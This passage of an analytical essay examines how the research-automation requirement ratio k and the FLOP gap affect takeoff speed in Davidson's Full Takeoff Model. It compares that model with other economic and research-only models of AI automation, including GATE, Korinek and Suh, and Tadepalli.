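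Differences between versions of the model are another reason not to rely on this figure. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045, while Davidson's summary reports 2.9 years and 2043. With 10,000 runs, chance moves the median by only about 0.05 years, so the difference must come from changes to the code or the parameters. These changes moved the median takeoff by 0.7 years, not much less than the one-year effect Davidson attributes to k.

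A paired test would measure how much takeoff speed depends on k. The modeller runs each random draw twice, once with the drawn k and once with k set to 1. Nothing else changes, so the difference between the two takeoff times is the effect of easier research in that draw, and a few hundred pairs would probably be enough for a good estimate of the average effect.

### How the redraw rule ties k to the gap

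Some combinations of parameters contradict what had happened by 2023. If AGI needs little compute, the gap is wide and research is easy to automate, AI from the largest training run by then should already have automated much of research. Davidson therefore resampled the parameters whenever they implied that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the general economy or more than 5% of AI research. This rule lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

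The rule also limits k. On the FTM's curve, the distance from 5% to 100% of a pool's tasks is about 1.36 times the gap. Let A be the AGI training requirement, C the effective compute in the largest existing run and G the gap in OOMs. Keeping research at or below 5% then requires

log₁₀(k) ≤ log₁₀(A ÷ C) − 1.36 × G

The limit on the general economy is similar but doesn't involve k. The distance from 1% to 100% of tasks is about 1.47 times the gap, so 1.47 × G can't exceed log₁₀(A ÷ C).

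With Davidson's best guesses, A is 10³⁶ FLOP and C is 3 × 10²⁴, so AGI is 11.5 OOMs away. A gap of 4 OOMs uses up 5.4 of these and leaves about 6, which allows a k of up to a million, so the rule has no practical effect. The limits are much tighter if AGI needs only 10³⁰ FLOP:

| Gap | Highest k the rule allows, AGI at 10³⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | about 640 |
| 3 OOMs | about 28 |
| 3.5 OOMs | about 6 |
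| 4 OOMs | none, because AI would already do over 1% of the general economy |

Among runs with a low AGI requirement, those with a high k therefore survive only if their gap is narrow. A simple comparison of the surviving runs overstates k's effect, because the runs with a high k have shorter takeoffs partly because research is easier and partly because their gaps are narrower. The paired test avoids this as long as the modeller applies the rule only to the version with the drawn k and keeps its partner regardless of what it implies about the present.

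### Resetting the rule for 2026

The 2023 limits in Davidson's rule are out of date. The estimates behind a k of 5 assume that by late 2026 AI could readily automate about 12% of research tasks and 5% of general-economy tasks, and a run that matches both figures would fail the rule on both counts.

The 2023 rule also keeps simulation runs that it should now remove, because it only checks whether AI is doing too much. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since mid-2022, the rate John Crox reported in 2025, the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses about 10²⁹ effective FLOP. With AGI at 10³⁶ FLOP, a 4-OOM gap and a k of 5, the FTM's curve implies that AI trained with that much compute can't do any research tasks. The rule would accept this result, even though it contradicts the evidence from AI companies.

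A rule for 2026 needs lower limits as well as upper ones. The modeller might keep runs in which AI can do 5% to 40% of research tasks and 1% to 10% of general-economy tasks. These ranges cover most of the uncertainty in the estimates. The modeller would also need to update the starting year and the size of the largest training run, because otherwise the new limits would apply to the AI of 2022.

The AGI requirement should now be part of the redraw. Davidson left it out because Bio Anchors had already lowered the probability of small requirements to reflect how limited AI was at the time, and redrawing would have counted that evidence twice. But the Bio Anchors distribution dates from 2020, so it can't reflect what AI could do in 2026. With a gap of 4 OOMs and a k of 5, placing 12% of research at 10²⁹ FLOP puts AGI at about 10^34.4 FLOP, more than an OOM below Davidson's best guess. If the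 AGI requirement stayed at 10³⁶ FLOP, the program could match the evidence only by drawing wide gaps and high values of k, even if the real explanation is that AGI takes less compute to train.

The same double counting can happen with k if a modeller uses company data to choose its range and then rejects runs that don't match the same data. The second step makes the result look more certain without adding any information. It is better to start with a wide range for k, based on the nature of the tasks, and then narrow it with the redraw rule.

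With a rule that has limits on both sides, a wider gap also goes with a higher k, whereas the 2023 rule allows a high k only with a narrow gap when AGI is easy to train. Under the two-sided rule, if AI can do 12% of research and 5% of the general economy, k is about 2.3 with a 2-OOM gap, 5.5 with a 4-OOM gap and 13 with a 6-OOM gap.

### What determines k's rank

A parameter's rank depends heavily on the range the modeller gives it. In the toy simulation, with a 4-OOM gap, raising k from 1 to 10 shortens general-economy takeoff by 1.2 years, and raising it from 1 to 100 by 2 years. With k at 1, widening the gap from 3 to 5 OOMs lengthens takeoff by 1.6 years. The gap therefore ranks above k if k goes up to 10, but below it if k goes up to 100.

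However, there is good evidence that the gap belongs above k in the ranking, even for a forecaster who thinks research is extremely easy to automate. At a gap of 4 OOMs, takeoff lasts 3.25 years when k is 1 and can't fall below 0.8 years, which is how long it takes at top speed. No value of k can therefore change it by more than about 2.5 years. Moving the gap from 1 to 8 OOMs, the whole range Davidson considers plausible, changes takeoff by 5.7 years.

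The range for k is also hard to set because it covers two kinds of uncertainty. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists two separate open questions: how much easier it will be to automate a large fraction of AI research, and how much easier it will be to automate all of it. Someone who is sure that programming is easy to automate but unsure about research taste would want a narrow range for the early tasks and a wide one for the last.

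A reviewer of Davidson's work argues in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that it is also misleading to fix the other parameters at their best guesses if the parameter being tested matters more when they take other values. The reviewer suggests averaging each parameter's effect over many values of the rest, testing parameters in pairs, and calculating how strongly each one correlates with takeoff speed across the random runs. The average and the paired tests show a parameter's own effect. The correlation also includes the effects of whatever tends to vary with the parameter, so it is better for deciding which parameter would be most informative to learn about.

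Several of the parameters that rank near k change its effect:

- **Software returns.** At the start of general-economy takeoff, raising k from 1 to 10 increases research by at least a third. If cumulative research eventually rises by a third too, software becomes 43% more efficient with returns of 1.25, but about twice as efficient with returns of 2.5.
- **The penalty for parallel research.** Suppose doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62%, an invented figure. A third more research then speeds up progress by just 22%, so a heavy penalty makes k less important.
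- **Bottlenecks.** When AI labour is plentiful and bottlenecks are mild, research speeds up by more than 1/(1 − f). If the toy simulation uses the square of this multiplier, still with a maximum of 10, raising k from 1 to 10 cuts takeoff from 1.9 years to 1.1. That is a 41% reduction instead of 37%, but it saves only 0.8 years instead of 1.2.

In the bottleneck example, k becomes more important in percentage terms but saves fewer years. Its rank could therefore depend on whether effects are measured in years or percentages, so it helps to say which one a result uses.

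The choice of pool makes an even bigger difference. Davidson's ranking doesn't apply to research takeoff, which stays the same in the toy simulation whatever k is. k would rank last in a test that measured only research takeoff, even though a higher k brings forward the date when AI can do all research.

The reviewer also wanted Davidson to test the possibility that AI able to do all software research is much easier to build than AI able to do every task. Changing the FTM's single k doesn't quite test this, because it also makes hardware research easier to automate. A modeller would have to lower the requirements for software research alone and compare the result with lowering them for both software and hardware research.

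### A small grid of k and gap size

For most purposes, a grid with three values of k and three gap sizes is more useful than a ranking. It takes only nine runs and shows how the two parameters interact. The values below come from the toy simulation. Each cell gives the length of general-economy takeoff, followed by the share of research AI can do when that takeoff begins.

| Gap | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 30 |
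|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 1.6 years, 20% | 0.8 years, 48% | 0.4 years, 79% |
| 4 OOMs | 3.25 years, 20% | 2.4 years, 34% | 1.6 years, 50% |
| 6 OOMs | 4.9 years, 20% | 4.0 years, 29% | 3.1 years, 40% |

Raising k from 1 to 5 shortens takeoff by 48% with a 2-OOM gap but by only 19% with a 6-OOM gap. In years, though, it saves 0.8 to 0.9 in every row. The formula for the toy simulation shows why:

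years saved = 1.4 × log₁₀(k) − 0.8 × (log₁₀ k)² ÷ G

Each order of magnitude (OOM) of k replaces an OOM at the slow start of takeoff, which takes up to 1.6 years, with one at top speed, which takes 0.2 years. The gap affects the formula only through its last term, which is small unless k covers much of the gap. The formula holds as long as AI can do less than 90% of research when general-economy takeoff begins.

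The FTM will give different numbers, especially in the first row, because Davidson estimates that crossing a 2-OOM gap without automation takes two or three years, compared with four in the toy simulation. Easier research can therefore save less time in the FTM.

Some cells fit the evidence much better than others. With a gap of 2 OOMs and a k of 30, AI that can do 5% of general-economy tasks can already do about 47% of research tasks. This is hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's report in October 2026 of no significant speed-up in its AI progress. With a gap of 6 OOMs and a k of 1, AI would be doing only 5% of research, but the work OpenAI's agents complete suggests a higher share. The most plausible k rises with the gap, from about 2 at the narrowest to about 13 at the widest. With these values, general-economy takeoff lasts about 1.2, 2.3 and 3.5 years as the gap widens, each a little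 under 30% shorter than with a k of 1.

A forecaster should publish the whole grid and mark the cells that fit current evidence, because averaging all nine cells would give the implausible corners as much weight as the rest. Each cell should include the takeoff time for both pools and the dates when AI can do 90% of research tasks and 100% of general-economy tasks. The forecaster should also note which pool's thresholds stayed fixed as k changed, since this determines whether a higher k brings AGI closer. If another parameter, such as the returns to software research, is as uncertain as the gap, the best use of nine more runs is to repeat the grid with a different value for that parameter.

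## Checking the result against models built differently

Varying k inside the FTM can't show whether the forecast depends on having two pools. That requires comparing the FTM with models that divide tasks differently. But published models also differ in their assumptions about investment, bottlenecks and what counts as automation, so it helps to see first what happens when only the division of tasks changes.

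### Changing only the design

The rows below come from the toy simulation. Each has a 4-OOM gap, and effective compute would grow by 0.5 OOM a year without automation.

| Design | General-economy takeoff |
|---|---|
| AI does no research | 8 years |
| One pool, research paid for out of general output | 4.8 years |
| Two pools, research ten times harder to automate (k = 0.1) | 4.7 years |
| One pool, AI does research directly (k = 1) | 3.25 years |
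| Two pools, k = 5 | 2.4 years |
| Two pools, k = 10 | 2.05 years |

In the second row, research receives a fixed share of the economy's output. Equipment accounts for half of production, so automating a share f of tasks multiplies research by only the square root of 1/(1 − f). The time in the third row is slightly too long, because k can't stay below 1 for the very last tasks.

Letting AI do research directly shortens takeoff by 4.75 years. Giving research its own task pool, with a k of 5, shortens it by another 0.9 years. The split therefore matters, but less than a fifth as much as whether AI's research work speeds up AI at all. When two published forecasts disagree, the first thing to compare is whether they include this speedup.

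### One automation index for both pools

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, come closest to Davidson's two pools. They break all work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by the computing power a machine needs to do the task. The automation index is the complexity below which machines can do every task at a given time. When Korinek and Suh add research to the model, they keep the same index but give research its own distribution of tasks. Φ is the share of general production tasks below the index, and Γ (gamma) is the share of research tasks below it.

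The requirement ratio is easy to express in these terms. If i is the level of the index, then

Γ(i) = Φ(k × i)

With a k of 10, machines can do the same share of research as they could do of general production if the index were ten times higher. On a logarithmic scale, the research distribution sits 1 OOM to the left of the general one. Korinek and Suh suggest in passing, without estimating the shift, that it might belong to the right instead, because research may involve more complex tasks on average. Their remark concerns the computing power for running AI rather than training it, so it is closer to a claim about runtime requirements. For those requirements, Davidson guessed that AI needs a tenth as much computing power to replace a researcher as to replace another worker.

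The automation index rises at a preset rate no matter how much research AI does, so takeoff speed is an input to the model. The paper's two AGI scenarios reach full automation in 20 years and in 5, a range taken from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Shifting the research distribution in either direction changes neither number.

It does change economic growth, because automated research makes the whole economy more productive. Korinek and Suh show that growth becomes explosive, with output heading to infinity in finite time, once

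Γ ÷ [(1 − Φ) × (1 − θ)] > 1

Here θ (theta) measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. The lower it is, the harder discoveries get as knowledge accumulates. Since 1 ÷ (1 − θ) is the returns to research, r, for the economy as a whole, the condition is the same as

r × Γ + Φ > 1

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses −2 for a similar parameter, which makes r one third. If k is 1, growth then becomes explosive when AI has automated 75% of both pools. On the straight-line curve with a 4-OOM gap, a k of 10 lowers the threshold to 70% of general production, with 90% of research automated. A k of 0.1 raises it to 80%, with 60% of research automated. Each five-point shift in the threshold corresponds to a quarter of an OOM of effective compute, or six months if effective compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year.

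So k has only a small effect here, and automation of general production matters more. Once AI does 99% of general production, it needs to do only 3% of research, because a highly automated economy can keep building machines that build more machines, some of which do research. The general economy matters much less in Davidson's model, which covers only a few years of AI progress. The proof assumes no wear on machines, a constant savings rate and milder bottlenecks than Davidson's, so the percentages are probably too low.

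### Paying for research out of general output

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, has a single pool of labour tasks, some of which are automated at the start. The automated share stays constant until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until AI can do every task.

The length of that line is also called a FLOP gap, but it is measured from the share already automated, while Davidson's is measured from 20%. If the starting share is 5% and the gap is 4 OOMs, AI reaches 20% after about 0.6 OOM, leaving only 3.4 OOMs between 20% and 100%. Copying a gap of 4 from the FTM into *GATE* therefore unintentionally shortens takeoff.

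AI researchers don't appear in the model at all. Software improves according to

growth of software efficiency = c × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

where S is software efficiency, c is a constant, φ sets how much harder improvements become as S rises, and λ sets how much extra spending helps. Hardware has an equation of the same form. Epoch AI chose total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately, and suggests lowering λ to represent research that depends heavily on people.

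AI still contributes indirectly, because automating more of the economy raises output and leaves more to spend on research. *GATE* treats research as though it used the same mix of tasks and equipment as everything else. In effect, k is 1, and equipment limits software research as much as it limits a factory. *GATE* can't show what happens if programming is easier to automate than accounting. It also fixes the order of automation, so companies can't choose to train AI for research first.

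Its takeoff could still be faster than the 4.8 years in the toy simulation. An imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to invest and, in the standard version, knows in advance how automation will unfold. The planner can therefore move a growing share of output into chips and research well before AI is doing much work. In the FTM, investors underrate AI until wake-up. This difference alone could explain why one model gives a fast takeoff and the other a slow one.

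Jones and Tonetti also have a single automation process, with research paid for out of general output, but they include a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. They calibrate the model on decades of American data and run it in two versions:

- **AI continues past trends.** Machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as in private business as a whole. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above trend.
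- **AI breaks with the past.** The difference is 9.5 percentage points, as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If machines can eventually do every task, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060.

Both are far slower than Davidson's forecast, but it would be wrong to attribute this to the number of pools, since the percentages measure different things. Jones and Tonetti count 81% of tasks as automated in 2023 because their list includes everything machines have taken over, such as threshing grain by hand. Davidson counts only the work people were paid for in 2020. The 81% is also unreliable because it is based on asking ChatGPT which tasks industries automated in each year.

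Bottlenecks explain more of the difference. With unlimited AI labour, the maximum speed-up in research is 1/(1 − f) raised to an exponent, which is 3 in Davidson's best guess but only about 1.4 in Jones and Tonetti. With the lower exponent, automating 60% of research speeds it up by at most 3.7 times instead of 16. Raising k from 1 to 10, which increases automation from 20% to 40% at the start of takeoff, also has less effect, speeding up research by at most 1.5 times instead of 2.4.

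Past automation is good evidence about bottlenecks but weaker evidence about how fast AI improves. Even the computer industry's 9.5 points a year is much smaller than the threefold yearly improvement in AI algorithms that John Crox reported. But a better algorithm doesn't increase how much a crane can lift, so the slow forecasts are more believable for the whole economy than for AI research.

### The argument for broad automation

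Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's argument that most of AI's value will come from broad automation seems at first to favour a single pool. A calculation by Jones and Tonetti supports part of this argument. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by only about 2%, or less if bottlenecks are severe. If AI did the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, output would rise by about 18%. The calculation holds everything else fixed, including the number of people doing the remaining work.

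But a small industry can have a large effect on AI progress. Suppose automated software research adds almost nothing to economic output in its first year but doubles the rate at which algorithms improve. That might affect takeoff speed more than automating every shop and bank would. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right about economic value while Davidson is right to model research separately.

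Of their claims, only the one about the order of automation would change a takeoff forecast. If AI takes over most remote jobs before it can do much research, k is 1 or less, and general-economy takeoff in the toy simulation lasts at least 3.25 years instead of 2.4. *GATE* comes from the same organisation, but it can't settle which comes first because its single task pool fixes the order by assumption.

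### Models of AI research alone

Other forecasters leave out the general economy, so they don't need to estimate k or the share of general-economy tasks that AI can do, which is one of the hardest numbers to measure. They can also use milestones that an AI company could observe internally.

The AI Futures Project's milestones run from an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports the group's estimate that the time between the two would be 1.5 years at full speed. In Gan's model of this period, compute doubles every six months, research speed rises with the square root of compute, and by the end AI makes research ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute.

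Under these assumptions, the estimate depends heavily on feedback. Over 18 months, compute grows 8-fold, which speeds up research about 2.8-fold. Better AI speeds it up another 10-fold. If companies kept using the Automated Coder for research instead of replacing it with better AI, the period would lengthen from 18 months to about 30 under Gan's equations.

Neither figure is a takeoff time in Davidson's sense. An Automated Coder might do 40% or 70% of AI research, depending on how much of research is programming, and might do any share of general-economy tasks. The end point is also more demanding than AGI, which only has to match a typical professional. Gan measures everything in between on a scale from 0 to 1 that doesn't correspond to a share of work. The 1.5 years is therefore compatible with a general-economy takeoff that begins long before the Automated Coder or well after it.

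#### When automating more tasks stops helping

In the FTM, there is nearly always enough computing power to run the AI workers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models what happens when there isn't. In this model, the numbers of chips and human researchers are fixed. AI can improve by becoming more capable, which lets it do a larger share of research tasks, or by becoming more efficient, which lets the same chips do more work on the tasks it can already do.

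Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 1,000 more. When AI can do half of the tasks, the people do one half and the AIs do the other, and research output doubles. If AI then learns to do 90% of the tasks, output doesn't change, because the company still has the equivalent of 2,000 researchers. In the toy simulation, going from 50% to 90% raises the multiplier from 2 to 10, which rests on the unstated assumption that the company has chips to do the work of 9,000 people. A higher k speeds up research only if that computing power exists.

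Tadepalli derives two conditions for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. When cumulative research doubles, the amount of AI labour that the chips supply must more than double. So must the ceiling on research output, meaning the most that people could produce with unlimited AI help. The first condition is about efficiency and the second about capability:

| | Times it doubles per doubling of research | 95% interval |
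|---|---|---|
| AI labour from the same chips (efficiency) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ceiling on research output (capability) | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

Both central estimates are above 1, but the first is only slightly above it. When the inputs are drawn at random, progress keeps accelerating in 49% of draws, and efficiency is the tighter limit in 80% of draws.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures the length of the longest tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The capability estimate is based on this length, which has doubled every four to seven months. To convert task length into a share of research, Tadepalli has to assume how common very long tasks are, which nobody has measured well. The estimate is still useful because it relies on a trend in research tasks rather than a guess about the whole economy.

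Neither condition involves k. A higher k gives research automation a head start, so AI does more of the research at a given level of technology. But in Tadepalli's equations, each doubling of the technology level removes the same fraction of the tasks that only people can do, whatever share AI started with. A higher k therefore makes acceleration start earlier but doesn't affect whether it lasts. In the toy simulation, too, k changes the date of research takeoff but not its length.

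The two models disagree about the last tasks, though. AI eventually does every task on the FTM's curve, but in Tadepalli's model it only approaches full automation. If each OOM of effective compute removed a quarter of the remaining human tasks, an AI that began at 20% would reach 75% after 4 OOMs, not 100%. Forecasters who find this more realistic would do better to report the time from 20% to 90% automation than a date for 100%.

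#### Faster than exponential

Ord removes even the division into tasks and studies how the speed of progress depends on AI's current level, A. In many earlier models, speed is proportional to a power of A, so A either grows at most exponentially or reaches infinity in finite time. Ord points out an intermediate case, in which speed is proportional to A × log(A) and the number of OOMs of improvement grows exponentially. An AI that is 10 times better than some starting point might be 100 times better after one year, 10,000 times better after two, and 100 million times better after three, without ever becoming infinite.

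This distinction matters less for takeoff forecasts than for what comes after AGI, which the FTM doesn't try to predict. AI has to cross only a few orders of magnitude to get from 20% to 100% of tasks, and it can do that quickly on either kind of path.

Ord also objects that many models of an intelligence explosion really describe an "efficiency explosion". They include growth in how many copies of an AI the same chips can run, but leave out research that makes each copy smarter. If companies can do both, such models understate how fast progress could be. Effective compute partly avoids this problem, since better algorithms in the FTM also produce more capable AI, but this assumes that one number can measure both efficiency and capability.

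### Using research-only models to improve a two-pool forecast

The toy simulation's tenfold limit on research speed was arbitrary, but research-only models give some idea of what the limit should be. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from AI that can do all AI research and put a 60% probability on the resulting explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would become ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it.

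A tenfold speedup is therefore possible, but it should take time to build up, whereas the toy simulation applies it as soon as AI can do 90% of research. If the speedup is capped at 3 instead, general-economy takeoff lasts 3.8 years in the one-pool version and 3.2 years with a k of 5. Splitting the pool then shortens takeoff by 15%, compared with 27% with the tenfold speedup. The true effect is probably between these figures, because a cap of 3 is cautious and an immediate tenfold speedup is too generous.

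*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) helps measure the research share. In Jones's model, a laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine is cheaper than a person, so the share of the research budget spent on machines can't exceed the share of tasks that machines do. If an AI company spends 15% of its research budget on running AI researchers, leaving out experiments, AI does at least 15% of the tasks.

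AI's true share of research could be much higher than its share of spending, because cheap AI takes up little of the budget. With Davidson's bottlenecks, AI that does half of research at a thousandth of the human cost accounts for only 9% of spending. The modeller therefore needs to know both how much the company spends on AI and how much cheaper AI is than humans.

Spending can also give an estimate of the share of tasks automated in the general economy. *GATE* chooses its starting share so that the fraction of world output spent on computing in the model matches the actual fraction. Applying the same method to both pools would give an estimate of k that doesn't depend on asking people which tasks AI can do. This estimate would have different errors from one based on task success rates, so agreement between the two would be fairly convincing.

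### Models with several kinds of research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors instead of two task pools. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, and richer economies spend more on research. Growth becomes explosive when these two feedbacks together outweigh the rising difficulty of making discoveries. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

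That is a much larger split than any considered so far. On the FTM's curve, AI that can do 100% of one pool and 5% of another implies a k of about 270,000 with a 4-OOM gap, and about 500 even with a 2-OOM gap. The 2026 evidence on automation fits a k of 1 to 30. The simulation is therefore good evidence that software research could drive explosive growth almost by itself, but not that the world is likely to pass through such a lopsided stage.

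The same research shows a weakness in the FTM's boundary between pools. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software feedback loop about a 50% chance of keeping progress accelerating on its own, the chip technology loop 65% and the chip production loop 80%. The FTM puts chip production in the general economy, where automation comes later, so a two-pool model can understate the loop that Forethought considers most likely to last. This may not matter much over two or three years, since factories take so long to build, but it could matter a great deal in a ten-year takeoff.

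### How many pools to use

| Model | Task pools | What increases automation | How AI's research work speeds up AI | Projected speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTM | General economy and AI research | Effective compute | Directly | Median general-economy takeoff of 2.9 years |
| Korinek and Suh | General production and research | An index that rises at a preset rate | It doesn't | Full automation in 5 or 20 years, by assumption |
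| *GATE* | One | Effective compute | Through research spending | Depends on the user's settings |
| Jones and Tonetti | One | Better machines | Through research spending | Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or explosive by 2060 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Several research sectors | Shares set for each sector | Directly | Singularity within six years |
| AI Futures Project, as modelled by Gan | Research only | A capability scale | Directly | 1.5 years from the Automated Coder |
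| Tadepalli | Research only | Level of AI technology | Directly | Lasting acceleration in 49% of draws |
| Ord | Research only, no separate tasks | Not modelled | Directly | None; studies which growth paths are possible |

One pool is enough for forecasting wages or economic growth over several decades, when a head start of a year or two for research makes little difference. It is also enough if k is small compared with the gap. In the toy simulation, a split shortens general-economy takeoff by about 16% when log₁₀(k) is a tenth of the gap in OOMs, regardless of the gap's size. For a 4-OOM gap, this means a k of 2.5. For smaller values of k, the error from using one pool is smaller than the error from almost any other parameter.

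Two pools are worth using when k is higher and the forecast must cover both AI research and the wider economy. For example, a government might want to know how much of the work at AI companies will be automated when AI starts to replace large numbers of office workers. A one-pool model always gives the same percentage of automation for both, and a research-only model gives no percentage for the wider economy. With a k of 5 and a gap of 4 OOMs, log₁₀(k) is 17% of the gap, so two pools are a reasonable default given the evidence from 2026.

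A research-only model is better for judging whether progress inside AI companies will keep accelerating. Adding the general economy would bring in several uncertain numbers that hardly affect the answer.

Splitting research further makes sense when AI is much better at some parts of it than at others and people can't easily move between them. As an invented example, suppose coding is 40% of research, running and analysing experiments 30%, and judgement about what to try next 30%. AI does 80% of the coding, 40% of the experimental work and 10% of the judgement, or 47% of all research. If everyone can do every job, research output rises by at least 89%. If programmers can't take over any of the judgement, and research needs the three in fixed proportions, output rises by only 11%, because the amount of judgement can't rise by more than that. A model with a single research pool can't represent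 the difference between these cases.

Numbers for each part are hard to find. Coding is the easiest to measure. For experiments, the modeller should count the work of designing and monitoring them but not the computing power they use. There is hardly any data on judgement. Cunningham and colleagues say their own model still lacks research taste, as well as separate sectors for software, hardware and data.

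Until companies publish such data, the most useful extra split is probably between software and hardware research. The FTM already models their other differences, so the modeller only has to choose a second k. For judgement, it is better to strengthen the bottleneck between research tasks and see how much the forecast changes. If it changes by years, a separate pool for judgement is worth building, even if its size is a rough guess.
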